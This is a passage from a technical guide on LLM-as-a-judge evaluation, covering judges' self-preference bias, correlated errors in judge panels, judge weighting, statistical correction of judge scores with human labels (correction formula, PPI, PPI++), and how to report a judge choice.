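An evaluator who uses one of these models to predict arena votes should therefore expect it to overrate its own answers. The comparison doesn't establish that the judges recognise their own writing. A model's answers reflect what its training rewarded, so they will tend to meet the standards it applies as a judge. Voters with other standards would choose those answers less often than the judge does, even if the judge couldn't identify them as its own.

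Because each battle has only one vote, we also can't tell from the 60.6% figure whether the judges share a bias or picked the answer most users would prefer every time. Either way, a unanimous panel is poor evidence of how a particular user will vote, since a coin toss would match 50% of the votes.

### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Questions with known answers avoid the noise of human votes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open-weight models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, general knowledge and programming. They call a judge's vote for its own answer legitimate if that answer is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful if its own is wrong and the other is correct.

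More accurate models voted for themselves more often, and they were usually right to. In maths pairs where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the times it chose its own. This is weak evidence of fairness, however, because a model whose answer was correct in 95% of such pairs would score 95% by voting for itself every time.

The pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong are more informative. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86% of these pairs in maths and 73% in general knowledge. Larger models generally did this more often than smaller ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

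But a judge can also vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation with a control. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and a rival correctly, then replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge chooses that answer over the correct one as often as it chose its own, it isn't favouring itself. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates.

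The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 evaluation pairs. The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The table shows four of the judges. The raw rate is how readily the judge voted for its own wrong answer, and the last column for each subject subtracts the rate for other models' wrong answers.

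| Judge | Maths, raw rate | Maths, after control | Knowledge, raw rate | Knowledge, after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.1% | −1.5 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 20.0 | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | −5.1 | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 65.4% | 23.3 |

The larger models kept more of their self-preference, except for Llama in maths. Their figures rest on few examples (only 20 for Qwen2.5 72B in maths) because strong models make few mistakes. GPT-4 showed the opposite bias on news summaries, where it was about 20 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's.

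The control shows whether a judge favours its own answers because they are its own, but an evaluator ranking models on a leaderboard has a wider problem. Suppose the judge and a rival each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge can solve half of the 30 questions the rival gets wrong. The judge passes every correct answer, 20% of wrong answers to questions it can solve, and 80% of wrong answers to questions it can't.

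All 30 of the judge's own mistakes are on questions it can't solve, so it passes 24 of them and gives itself 94%. It passes 15 of the rival's mistakes, 3 on questions it can solve and 12 on questions it can't, so the rival gets 85%. The judge applies the same standard to both models but still gains 9 points on the rival. A sibling model that fails on the same questions would gain as much. Roytburg and colleagues' control would correctly show no self-preference here, but the leaderboard would still be wrong.

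### Whether stronger models are more biased

Anyone choosing the most capable model as the default judge needs to know whether capability increases this bias. In April 2026, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues, tested 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored the models' answers to 100 everyday requests on a 10-point scale. Each model then compared its own answers with other models' answers that had scored within 0.25 points of them, seeing every pair in both orders.

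The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when two other models had written the answers. They also tested whether each model could identify the better answer when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. The table shows six of the 20 models.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference (points) | Recognised a much better answer |
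|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight models significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others. The data offer little support for a general trend of stronger models being more biased, although Yang and colleagues write that they often are. Across the 20 models, the correlation between self-preference and the ability to recognise a much better answer is only about 0.17. The safer conclusion is that capability doesn't protect against self-preference, as LongCat's results show.

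The baseline also corrects for less than the paper suggests. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts, regardless of which style it favours. A judge that both writes and favours long answers would still show self-preference after the correction. This hardly matters for a leaderboard, because the judge's score is too high either way, but it affects the remedy. Changing the instructions on length might help such a judge, while hiding the author's identity would not.

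Self-preference may also depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to meet instructions that a program can check. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), judges scoring stories only slightly favoured those from their own model family. An evaluator therefore can't correct a judge's score on one test by subtracting the bias measured on another.

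### Changing what the judge sees or does

Evaluators already remove the systems' names from the prompt, but frontier judges can still distinguish their own answers from others', as Mahbub and Feng note in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Mahbub and Feng tried to make authorship harder to recognise by changing the answers' wording, for example by replacing words with synonyms. Rewording can't remove the advantage in the 94% and 85% example, which doesn't depend on recognition. Heavier rewriting also risks changing the quality the judge is supposed to assess.

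Having judges reason before giving a verdict has had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues used the stricter control and found no consistent benefit, and the Qwen models' self-preference seemed to increase.

Yang and colleagues had more success with a structured prompt that has the judge pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five choices decides the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. LongCat's self-preference fell by 69.9% but was still about 9 points.

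### Excluding judges from their own provider

A stricter remedy is to bar a model from judging any system made by its own developer. This removes direct self-preference and most family preference. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges includes a warning about judges giving higher scores to related models, so the problem extends beyond a model's own answers.

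Excluding battles that involve a judge's own family can remove much of the data when a few companies make most of the leading systems. Han and Kim would have lost between 31% and 63% of their battles, depending on the judge, and chose to measure the bias instead.

If judges don't grade models from their own family, different judges grade different systems, so differences in strictness can distort the ranking. In Abdoli and colleagues' study, which followed this rule, Claude Opus 4.7 was 6.1 points too lenient on average and GPT-5.4 was 1.1 points too strict. If these errors applied to all systems, an OpenAI model graded only by Opus would get 7.2 points more than an equally good Anthropic model graded only by GPT-5.4. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing one judge from a company with no system in the comparison. Otherwise, several judges have to grade some of the same systems so that the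 evaluator can estimate and subtract the differences in strictness.

Models from different companies can also be related, because developers often train a model on text written by another company's model. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour such "student" models when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text. They consider this bias harder to detect than those already known. An evaluator may be unable to tell which systems this bias affects, because developers don't always disclose their training data.

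Judges can also favour systems from an unrelated company. In Han and Kim's study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna overrated Anthropic's systems by more than any of the five judges overrated its own provider's systems. Excluding Luna from battles involving OpenAI systems would not have removed its largest bias.

### Why a majority vote can repeat the same mistake

Using several judges seems to solve the problem, since each contestant's bias towards itself affects only one vote. If a judge raises its own win rate by 10 points, averaging the verdicts of five judges cuts that advantage to 2 points. Verga and colleagues popularised such panels in 2024. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that the Verga panel, made up of smaller models from different families, outperformed single large judges on six datasets.

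The argument for using a panel of judges rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If every voter is right more than half the time and they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. But language models don't err independently, because they are trained on similar text with similar methods.

Suppose every judge is right on 80% of items. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, all the judges are wrong on the same 10% of items, perhaps because a wrong answer sounds convincing, and each judge errs independently on one in nine of the rest. Each judge's total error rate is still 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 20%.

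| Number of judges | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 90.0% |

No number of these judges can exceed 90% accuracy, so a single judge that is right 92% of the time would be more accurate than a panel of a thousand of them.

Kohli measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 items in each of three datasets, deciding either whether one statement follows from another or which explanation fits a story. 100 people had also labelled each item, and their majority label counted as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two answers.

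The paper converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges. On MNLI, the main dataset, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. In the example with the blind spot, φ is 0.44, the same value Kohli measured on RewardBench.

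| Dataset | Effective votes of nine judges | Majority of the panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel scored below the best single judge on three datasets and an insignificant 0.2 points above it on the fourth. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

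Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

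Some of this correlation may come from the labels, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and the majority label on those isn't always the only defensible answer. But ambiguity can't explain all of it, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. In these datasets, judges choose from fixed labels or between two answers, so the correlation could be different when they score essays or long reports.

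Han and Kim's panel of five also failed to beat its best members at ranking arena systems.

### Giving better judges more weight

A simple majority gives a poor judge the same vote as a good one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model with a number γ for each judge, which measures how sharply it distinguishes between systems:

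P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(s_i − s_j)))

If system i is one point stronger than system j, a judge with a γ of 2 prefers system i 88% of the time, while a judge with a γ of 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time. A γ near 0 means the judge is close to guessing, so its verdicts hardly affect the ranking. The method estimates the systems' strengths and the judges' γ values together, without human labels.

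In simulations, ignoring the differences between judges made the results worse as the data grew, because the margins of error shrank around slightly wrong strength estimates and made the ranking look more certain than it was. The new model's 95% intervals contained the true strength about 95% of the time, though the researchers had generated the data from that same model. They also report closer agreement with human preferences on several public benchmarks, particularly when the pool includes both good and noisy judges.

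But the method can only measure how well each judge fits the common ranking. Suppose three of four judges favour long answers and the fourth agrees with people. The three produce a consistent ranking by length, so they get high weights and the fourth gets a low one. Xu and colleagues caution that γ doesn't measure objective correctness.

The model also has no term for self-preference. An evaluator could add one that applies only when a judge compares its own system with another, much as AlpacaEval's correction has a term for length. The term would estimate how much more a judge favours its own system than the other judges do. Setting it to zero would remove that excess, but not a preference that the other judges share.

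Decentralized Arena, an automated leaderboard, has the competing models judge one another, so no single company's model decides the ranking and each model's bias toward its own answers has little effect. Bias toward a model's family can still add up across judges. If 6 of 20 models come from one company, and each raises the other five's win rates by 10 points when judging them, then each of the six gains 10 × 5/19, or about 2.6 points, when judged by the other 19 models. Capping each company's total weight would reduce this advantage.

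Some of these methods give more weight to the judgments of models that win more comparisons. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier example, Full Triplet Ranking, which assigns each model a reputation based on its win rate. This weighting has some justification, since Chen, Wei and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between a model's accuracy in answering questions and its accuracy in judging answers to them. But it can reinforce an initial error, because a model that the panel overrates gets more influence over the next ranking.

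Kohli tested whether weighting the judges could make up for a panel's correlated errors. Weighting them by accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and made no difference on the other three datasets, even though the weights came from correct labels that an evaluator would not normally have. The best stable method closed only about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

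### When a panel is worth its cost

A panel is useful when the evaluator can't tell which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. The best judge also changed with the dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI with 84.2%, but an evaluator who chose it for that result and then used it on MNLI would have got 68.3%, less than the panel's 72.0%.

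Panels also help when every plausible judge is either being evaluated itself or from the same family as a model that is. Averaging reduces favouritism that the judges don't share, and comparing their verdicts on each system shows which judges favour which systems. A small panel is enough for this. In Kohli's study, five judges provided 1.96 effective votes and the next four added only 0.22.

Disagreement within a panel can show which items most need human review. On MNLI, the panel's majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous items but only 63.1% of the others. People can check the disputed items first, along with a sample of the unanimous ones to catch mistakes the judges share.

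The price of a panel depends mainly on which models are in it. Soumik compared ways of reducing bias in five judges, in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*. The best configuration used Gemini 2.5 Flash and agreed with the reference labels 71.0% of the time, at about $0.001 per evaluation. The best frontier configuration used Claude Sonnet 4 and reached 69.5%, at about $0.015. At these prices, 10,000 comparisons would cost $50 with five cheap judges, $150 with one frontier judge and $750 with five frontier judges.

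The $600 difference between using one frontier judge and using five could instead pay for human labels. Yang and colleagues assume that annotators earn $25 an hour and take two to three minutes per answer. At that rate, $600 would buy between 480 and 720 labels. Detecting a 4-point difference between two judges in the GuessArena example takes 590, which is within that range. If one judge proves clearly better on these labels, it can replace the panel for the rest of the evaluation.

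## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

An evaluator can use human labels to choose a judge and also to estimate how often that judge errs, then use those error rates to correct the judge's scores. The corrected score is unbiased under certain assumptions, but it is less certain than the raw score. With a poor judge, it can be less certain than an estimate from the human labels alone.

### From the observed pass rate to the true one

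An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work back from its pass rate to the true share of good answers:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The lenient judge in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.40, so it passes 82.8% of answers from a system whose true rate is 60%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.828 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.228 / 0.38 = 0.60.

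The denominator is J, the factor by which the judge shrinks the gaps between systems. Dividing by J enlarges both those gaps and any chance error in the observed rate. The variance grows by a factor of 1/J², which is about 7 for the lenient judge and 1.4 for the careful judge with a J of 0.85. On 1,000 answers, the correction widens the 95% margin of error on the lenient judge's pass rate from ±2.3 points to ±6.2.

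That calculation treats the error rates as known, but the evaluator has to estimate them from a calibration set. Suppose people label another 200 random answers from the same system and find 120 good and 80 bad. The estimate of specificity then depends on only 80 answers, and the margin grows to ±13.5 points. With the careful judge, it would be ±5.5 points. Even with unlimited verdicts from each judge, the margins would still be ±12.0 and ±4.1 points.

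If the evaluator used only the 200 human labels, the margin would be ±6.8 points. Correcting the lenient judge's scores therefore gives a less precise estimate than using the labels alone. The careful judge makes the estimate somewhat more precise, but the evaluator still needs the labels.

### A confidence interval for the corrected score

Evaluators usually report a judge's pass rate without a margin of error, or with one that ignores the judge's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first released in November 2025, combine the correction formula with an interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

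[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ is the specificity estimated from m₀ bad answers, and q₁ is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ good ones. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance in each direction.

Small calibration sets need an adjustment. A judge that happens to give a failing verdict to all 20 bad answers in the set would have an estimated specificity of 1 and no apparent uncertainty. Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts behind each error rate, which lowers this estimate to 21/22, or 0.95. They also add about two passes and two fails to the counts for the observed rate, shift the centre of the interval slightly and limit it to the range 0% to 100%.

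They tested the method by simulating a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels. This judge overrates systems with a true pass rate below 75% and underrates those above it. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true pass rates, intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except near 75%, where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. The method's intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

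The evaluator can narrow the interval by labelling more of whichever kind of answer, good or bad, causes more uncertainty. If this judge passes half of the answers, the best split of 200 labels is about 127 bad answers and 73 good ones. But an evaluator seldom knows which answers are bad before people label them. Labelling mostly answers that the judge failed, in order to find bad ones, would make specificity look too high unless the evaluator reweighted the sample.

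A corrected score can be better on average and still produce a worse ranking. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six early chatbots from Chatbot Arena votes, using several judges and 100 random splits of the data. The table shows how often each method ranked all six in the same order as the human votes.

| Judge | Share of battles used for calibration | Correct order from raw scores | Correct order after correction |
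|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already gave nearly the right order, so with few human labels the correction mostly added noise. An evaluator who only needs a ranking may do better without the correction.

Lee and colleagues also calculated when their method beats spending all the labels on direct human evaluation. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%. At 90%, the method has the lower variance for systems with a true rate between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on arena battles, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

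### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels but doesn't divide by J. It adds the average difference between human and judge to the judge's average score:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on labelled answers

If the lenient judge passes 82.8% of the unlabelled answers and its pass rate on the labelled ones is 22.8 points above the human rate, the estimated human pass rate on the unlabelled answers is 82.8 − 22.8 = 60%. The method also works for ratings on a scale.

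A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

If the judge scores the labelled answers higher than the rest, the sample probably contains unusually good answers, so the formula lowers the human average. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best λ is small for a poor judge, so apart from the noise in estimating λ, PPI++ is never less precise than the human labels alone. The table compares the methods on the earlier example, with 1,000 judged answers, another 200 with human labels and a true rate of 60%.

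| Method | Margin with the lenient judge | Margin with the careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Correction formula | ±13.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| PPI | ±6.6 points | ±4.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.1 points | ±4.3 points |

The order of the three judge-based methods holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the correction formula for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible for pass/fail verdicts. They also tested the methods on arena battles between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes for 10% of the battles. The correction formula gave almost useless 90% intervals, 76 to 96 points wide,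 while those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide.

However, the 41 to 49 votes in each calibration set would alone give an interval only about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges evidently added nothing here, which is plausible because their J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

An evaluator can use the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores to predict how many human labels PPI++ will save. When unlabelled answers are plentiful, the fraction saved at a given precision is about the square of this correlation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of arena votes. If the votes were evenly split and the judge erred equally often in both directions, the correlation would be 2 × 0.683 − 1 = 0.37, and PPI++ would save only 13% of the labels.

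When comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their automatic scores on each input. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested such comparisons on machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* The 95% intervals from one LLM-based metric alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time, while PPI++ intervals with the same metric did so nearly 95% of the time. Using separate inputs for the two systems, rather than the same ones, raised the variance by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset. Gao et al. also warn that the usual significance test can give too many false positives when there are few labels.

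An evaluator can get much of the benefit by using the judge's scores to choose which answers people label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten groups by judge score, sampled each group in proportion to its size and averaged only the human labels. On three sets of human preferences, sampling without these groups raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62%. After grouping, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Grouped sampling is simpler than PPI++ and keeps the judge's scores out of the estimate, though ten groups can be too many when there are very few labels.

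### When several systems share one calibration set

Reusing human labels across systems lowers the cost per system, but it biases PPI's estimate when the share of good answers differs between systems. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 grades calibration answers of which 75% are good. It passes 75% of them, so the average difference between human and judge labels is zero. On a new system with 50% good answers, the judge passes 60%, and PPI would leave that figure unchanged. The correction formula gives the right answer, (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 50%.

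Lee and colleagues chose the correction formula for this reason, despite its wider intervals. But it only works if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed in May 2026 what happens if it doesn't. When an evaluator uses error rates from one system to correct another system's score, the corrected score is off by

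(θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity) / J

Here θ is the true rate of the system whose score is being corrected, the differences are the judge's rates on that system minus its rates on the calibration system, and J is the judge's value on the calibration system. When J is low, a small difference in error rates therefore causes a large error in the score.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without seeing the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions were used as the calibration set. In the shared design, Qwen was the established system with labels and Gemma was a new system without any. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

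| Method | Maths (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction formula, Qwen's labels for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction formula, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number as the shared design | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
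| PPI++, separate labels, twice as many | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma, the better system, 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but 74.6% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's rates to Gemma therefore treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong, which would lower its score by about 46 points according to Fiedler's formula.

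PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and both of its intervals missed the true value. The judge's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, which Fiedler sees as a reason to doubt every estimate. Adapting PPI++ so that systems can share labels doesn't help either, because Fiedler proved that λ must then equal 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the correction formula.

Comparing J between the two systems gives some warning that a shared correction may mislead. In biology, the difference in J was clear. In maths, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.25 to 0.02, so a test would have found no significant difference, but the shared correction still wrongly showed Qwen ahead.

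Raw scores can also give nearly the right lead by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large, as the judge, gave Gemma a raw score of 72.3% and Qwen 69.8%, when the true rates were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, so the raw lead of 2.5 points was close to the true lead of 2.6. An evaluator who saw only the lead would have no reason to suspect that the scores were inflated.

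### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased statistical method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge grades.

The proof covers methods that use pass/fail verdicts on a random sample of answers but no information about the individual requests. The theorem assumes that the judge's accuracy (its rate of agreement with the true labels) is at least 50% and no higher than the system's accuracy (its true pass rate).

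Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method of this kind can beat PPI++ with the best λ. The saving is therefore at most the squared correlation between verdicts and true labels. They then show that this squared correlation can't exceed 0.5 under the assumption about accuracy.

Suppose a system gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and the judge makes 10 mistakes. At best, the judge catches all 10 bad answers and wrongly fails 10 good ones. Only half of its 20 fails are correct, and the squared correlation is 0.44, so the evaluator needs 44% fewer human labels. If the judge instead misses five bad answers and wrongly fails five good ones, the evaluator needs only 20% fewer. So when a system rarely fails, a judge that errs as often as the system can't give a clear count of the failures.

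High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. If a system is right 95% of the time and a judge fails a random 5% of its answers, the judge's average score is exactly right and it agrees with the true labels on 90.5% of answers. But its verdicts don't reduce the number of labels needed, because they are unrelated to which answers are correct. The evaluator also needs the labels to find out that the average is right.

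Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings in labels on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, and for GPT-4's verdicts in MT-Bench. The savings were below half, and often far smaller, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. They were below half even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. Using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, instead of a yes or no, increased the savings to slightly more than half for Llama 3 70B. The savings still didn't exceed half for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the judge.

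The limit on label savings is higher when judging is easier than answering. In a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it judges can save up to 75% of the labels. Reference answers and detailed rubrics can make judging easier than answering.

The theorem often doesn't apply to win rates, because a system with a 50% win rate is less "accurate" in this sense than almost any judge. But large savings are still difficult. At that win rate, a judge must agree with about 85% of the votes to save half of the labels, and the LLM judges in the DSArena study agreed with 66% to 67%.

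### What happens when systems overtake the default judge

A default judge saves fewer human labels as systems improve, even if its error rates stay the same. The careful judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, can save up to 73% of the labels for a system that is right 60% of the time, but at most 41% for one that is right 95% of the time. If the stronger system's mistakes are also harder to detect and specificity falls to 0.60, the maximum saving is 20%.

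Raw scores from a judge that is less accurate than the systems it scores can rank those systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks two-choice questions by comparing each response with its own answer, and its own answers are right 80% of the time. System X answers correctly every question the judge gets right and half of those the judge gets wrong, so its true score is 90%. System Y gets everything right. The judge gives X 90%, because X also matches it on the questions both get wrong, but gives Y only 80%. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge always reverses the order of systems that are right whenever the judge is right. On MMLU, they found that Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate, ranked the ten leading models badly out of order, though it did not fully reverse them.

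To correct a new system's score reliably, an evaluator needs human labels on a random sample of that system's own answers. Labels collected when the evaluator chose the judge aren't enough, because they come from older systems.

Changing the judge is much cheaper because, as Fiedler notes, the evaluator can run a new judge on the answers people have already labelled. It is therefore worth storing the answers along with the labels. A stronger judge may restore much of the saving for older and weaker systems. But there may be no stronger judge for the newest frontier system, in which case the evaluator has to make judging easier, for example with reference answers, or pay for more human labels.

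## Reporting which judge was chosen and why

An evaluator might justify a default judge in one sentence: "We use model X because it agrees best with human raters, and other judges score too high." Both claims may be true, but a reader can't check either of them without knowing:

- which version of model X graded the answers, and with what prompt
- who the raters were, how many answers they labelled and how often they agreed with each other
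- how many other judges the evaluator tried, and how far behind they were
- how high "too high" is, and compared with what

The second claim may not be a good reason if the evaluator publishes only a ranking, since a lenient judge can still get the order right.

### The same choice with its evidence

The statement below gives readers what they need to check the choice. The evaluation, the judges and all the numbers are invented.

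> We ranked ten customer-support chatbots with Judge A, version A-2026-08-12, which we ran from 5 to 9 October 2026 at temperature 0 with medium reasoning. For each of 500 requests, the judge saw a chatbot's answer and a fixed opponent's answer and scored both from 1 to 10. We ran every comparison in both orders and averaged each answer's scores. The higher average won, and a tie counted as half a win. The appendix contains the full prompt. We tested three judges with the same prompt, which we had written using other requests. Three experienced support agents independently scored a random sample of 600 comparisons, 60 per chatbot, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer.

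| Rater (invented data) | Agreement with a human rater | Cohen's kappa | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Average score for the chatbots | Scores of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another human | 72% | 0.52 | | 6.3 | 27% |
| Judge A | 70% | 0.48 | 0.87 | 6.6 | 31% |
| Judge B | 66% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 8.1 | 74% |
| Judge C | 68% | 0.45 | 0.82 | 7.2 | 45% |

> Judge A's agreement with the human raters was 2 points higher than Judge C's (95% interval −1 to 5), so we do not claim that it agrees with people better. We chose it because its average score is closest to the human average, and we publish average scores as well as ranks. Judge A's maker also built two of the ten chatbots. Compared with the human raters, Judge A raised those two chatbots' win rates by 3 points more than the other eight chatbots' (−7 to 13). Over five runs on the labelled sample, Judge A changed its verdict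 at least once on 9% of comparisons, and any two runs differed on 4% on average. Judge C, whose maker has no chatbot in the comparison, ranked the same chatbot first but reversed the order of 5 of the 45 chatbot pairs. We have published all answers, human scores and judge outputs.

### Version, prompt and settings

A product name can cover several models that judge differently. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, note that some studies name their judge only as "ChatGPT". Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judge the same answers. Switching from 4.5 to 4.6 reversed the order of about 5 of 45 pairs of systems on Arena-Hard and lowered the average MT-Bench score from 8.33 to 7.64. Readers need the dates of the judging as well as the version number, because a provider can change how it runs a model without changing that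 number.

Small changes to the prompt's wording can also affect which answer a judge prefers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two judges two wordings of the same prompt. The preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions for each judge). The answers were close in quality, so chance may explain some of these changes. Still, readers can't repeat the test if an evaluator publishes only the rubric and not the exact prompt.

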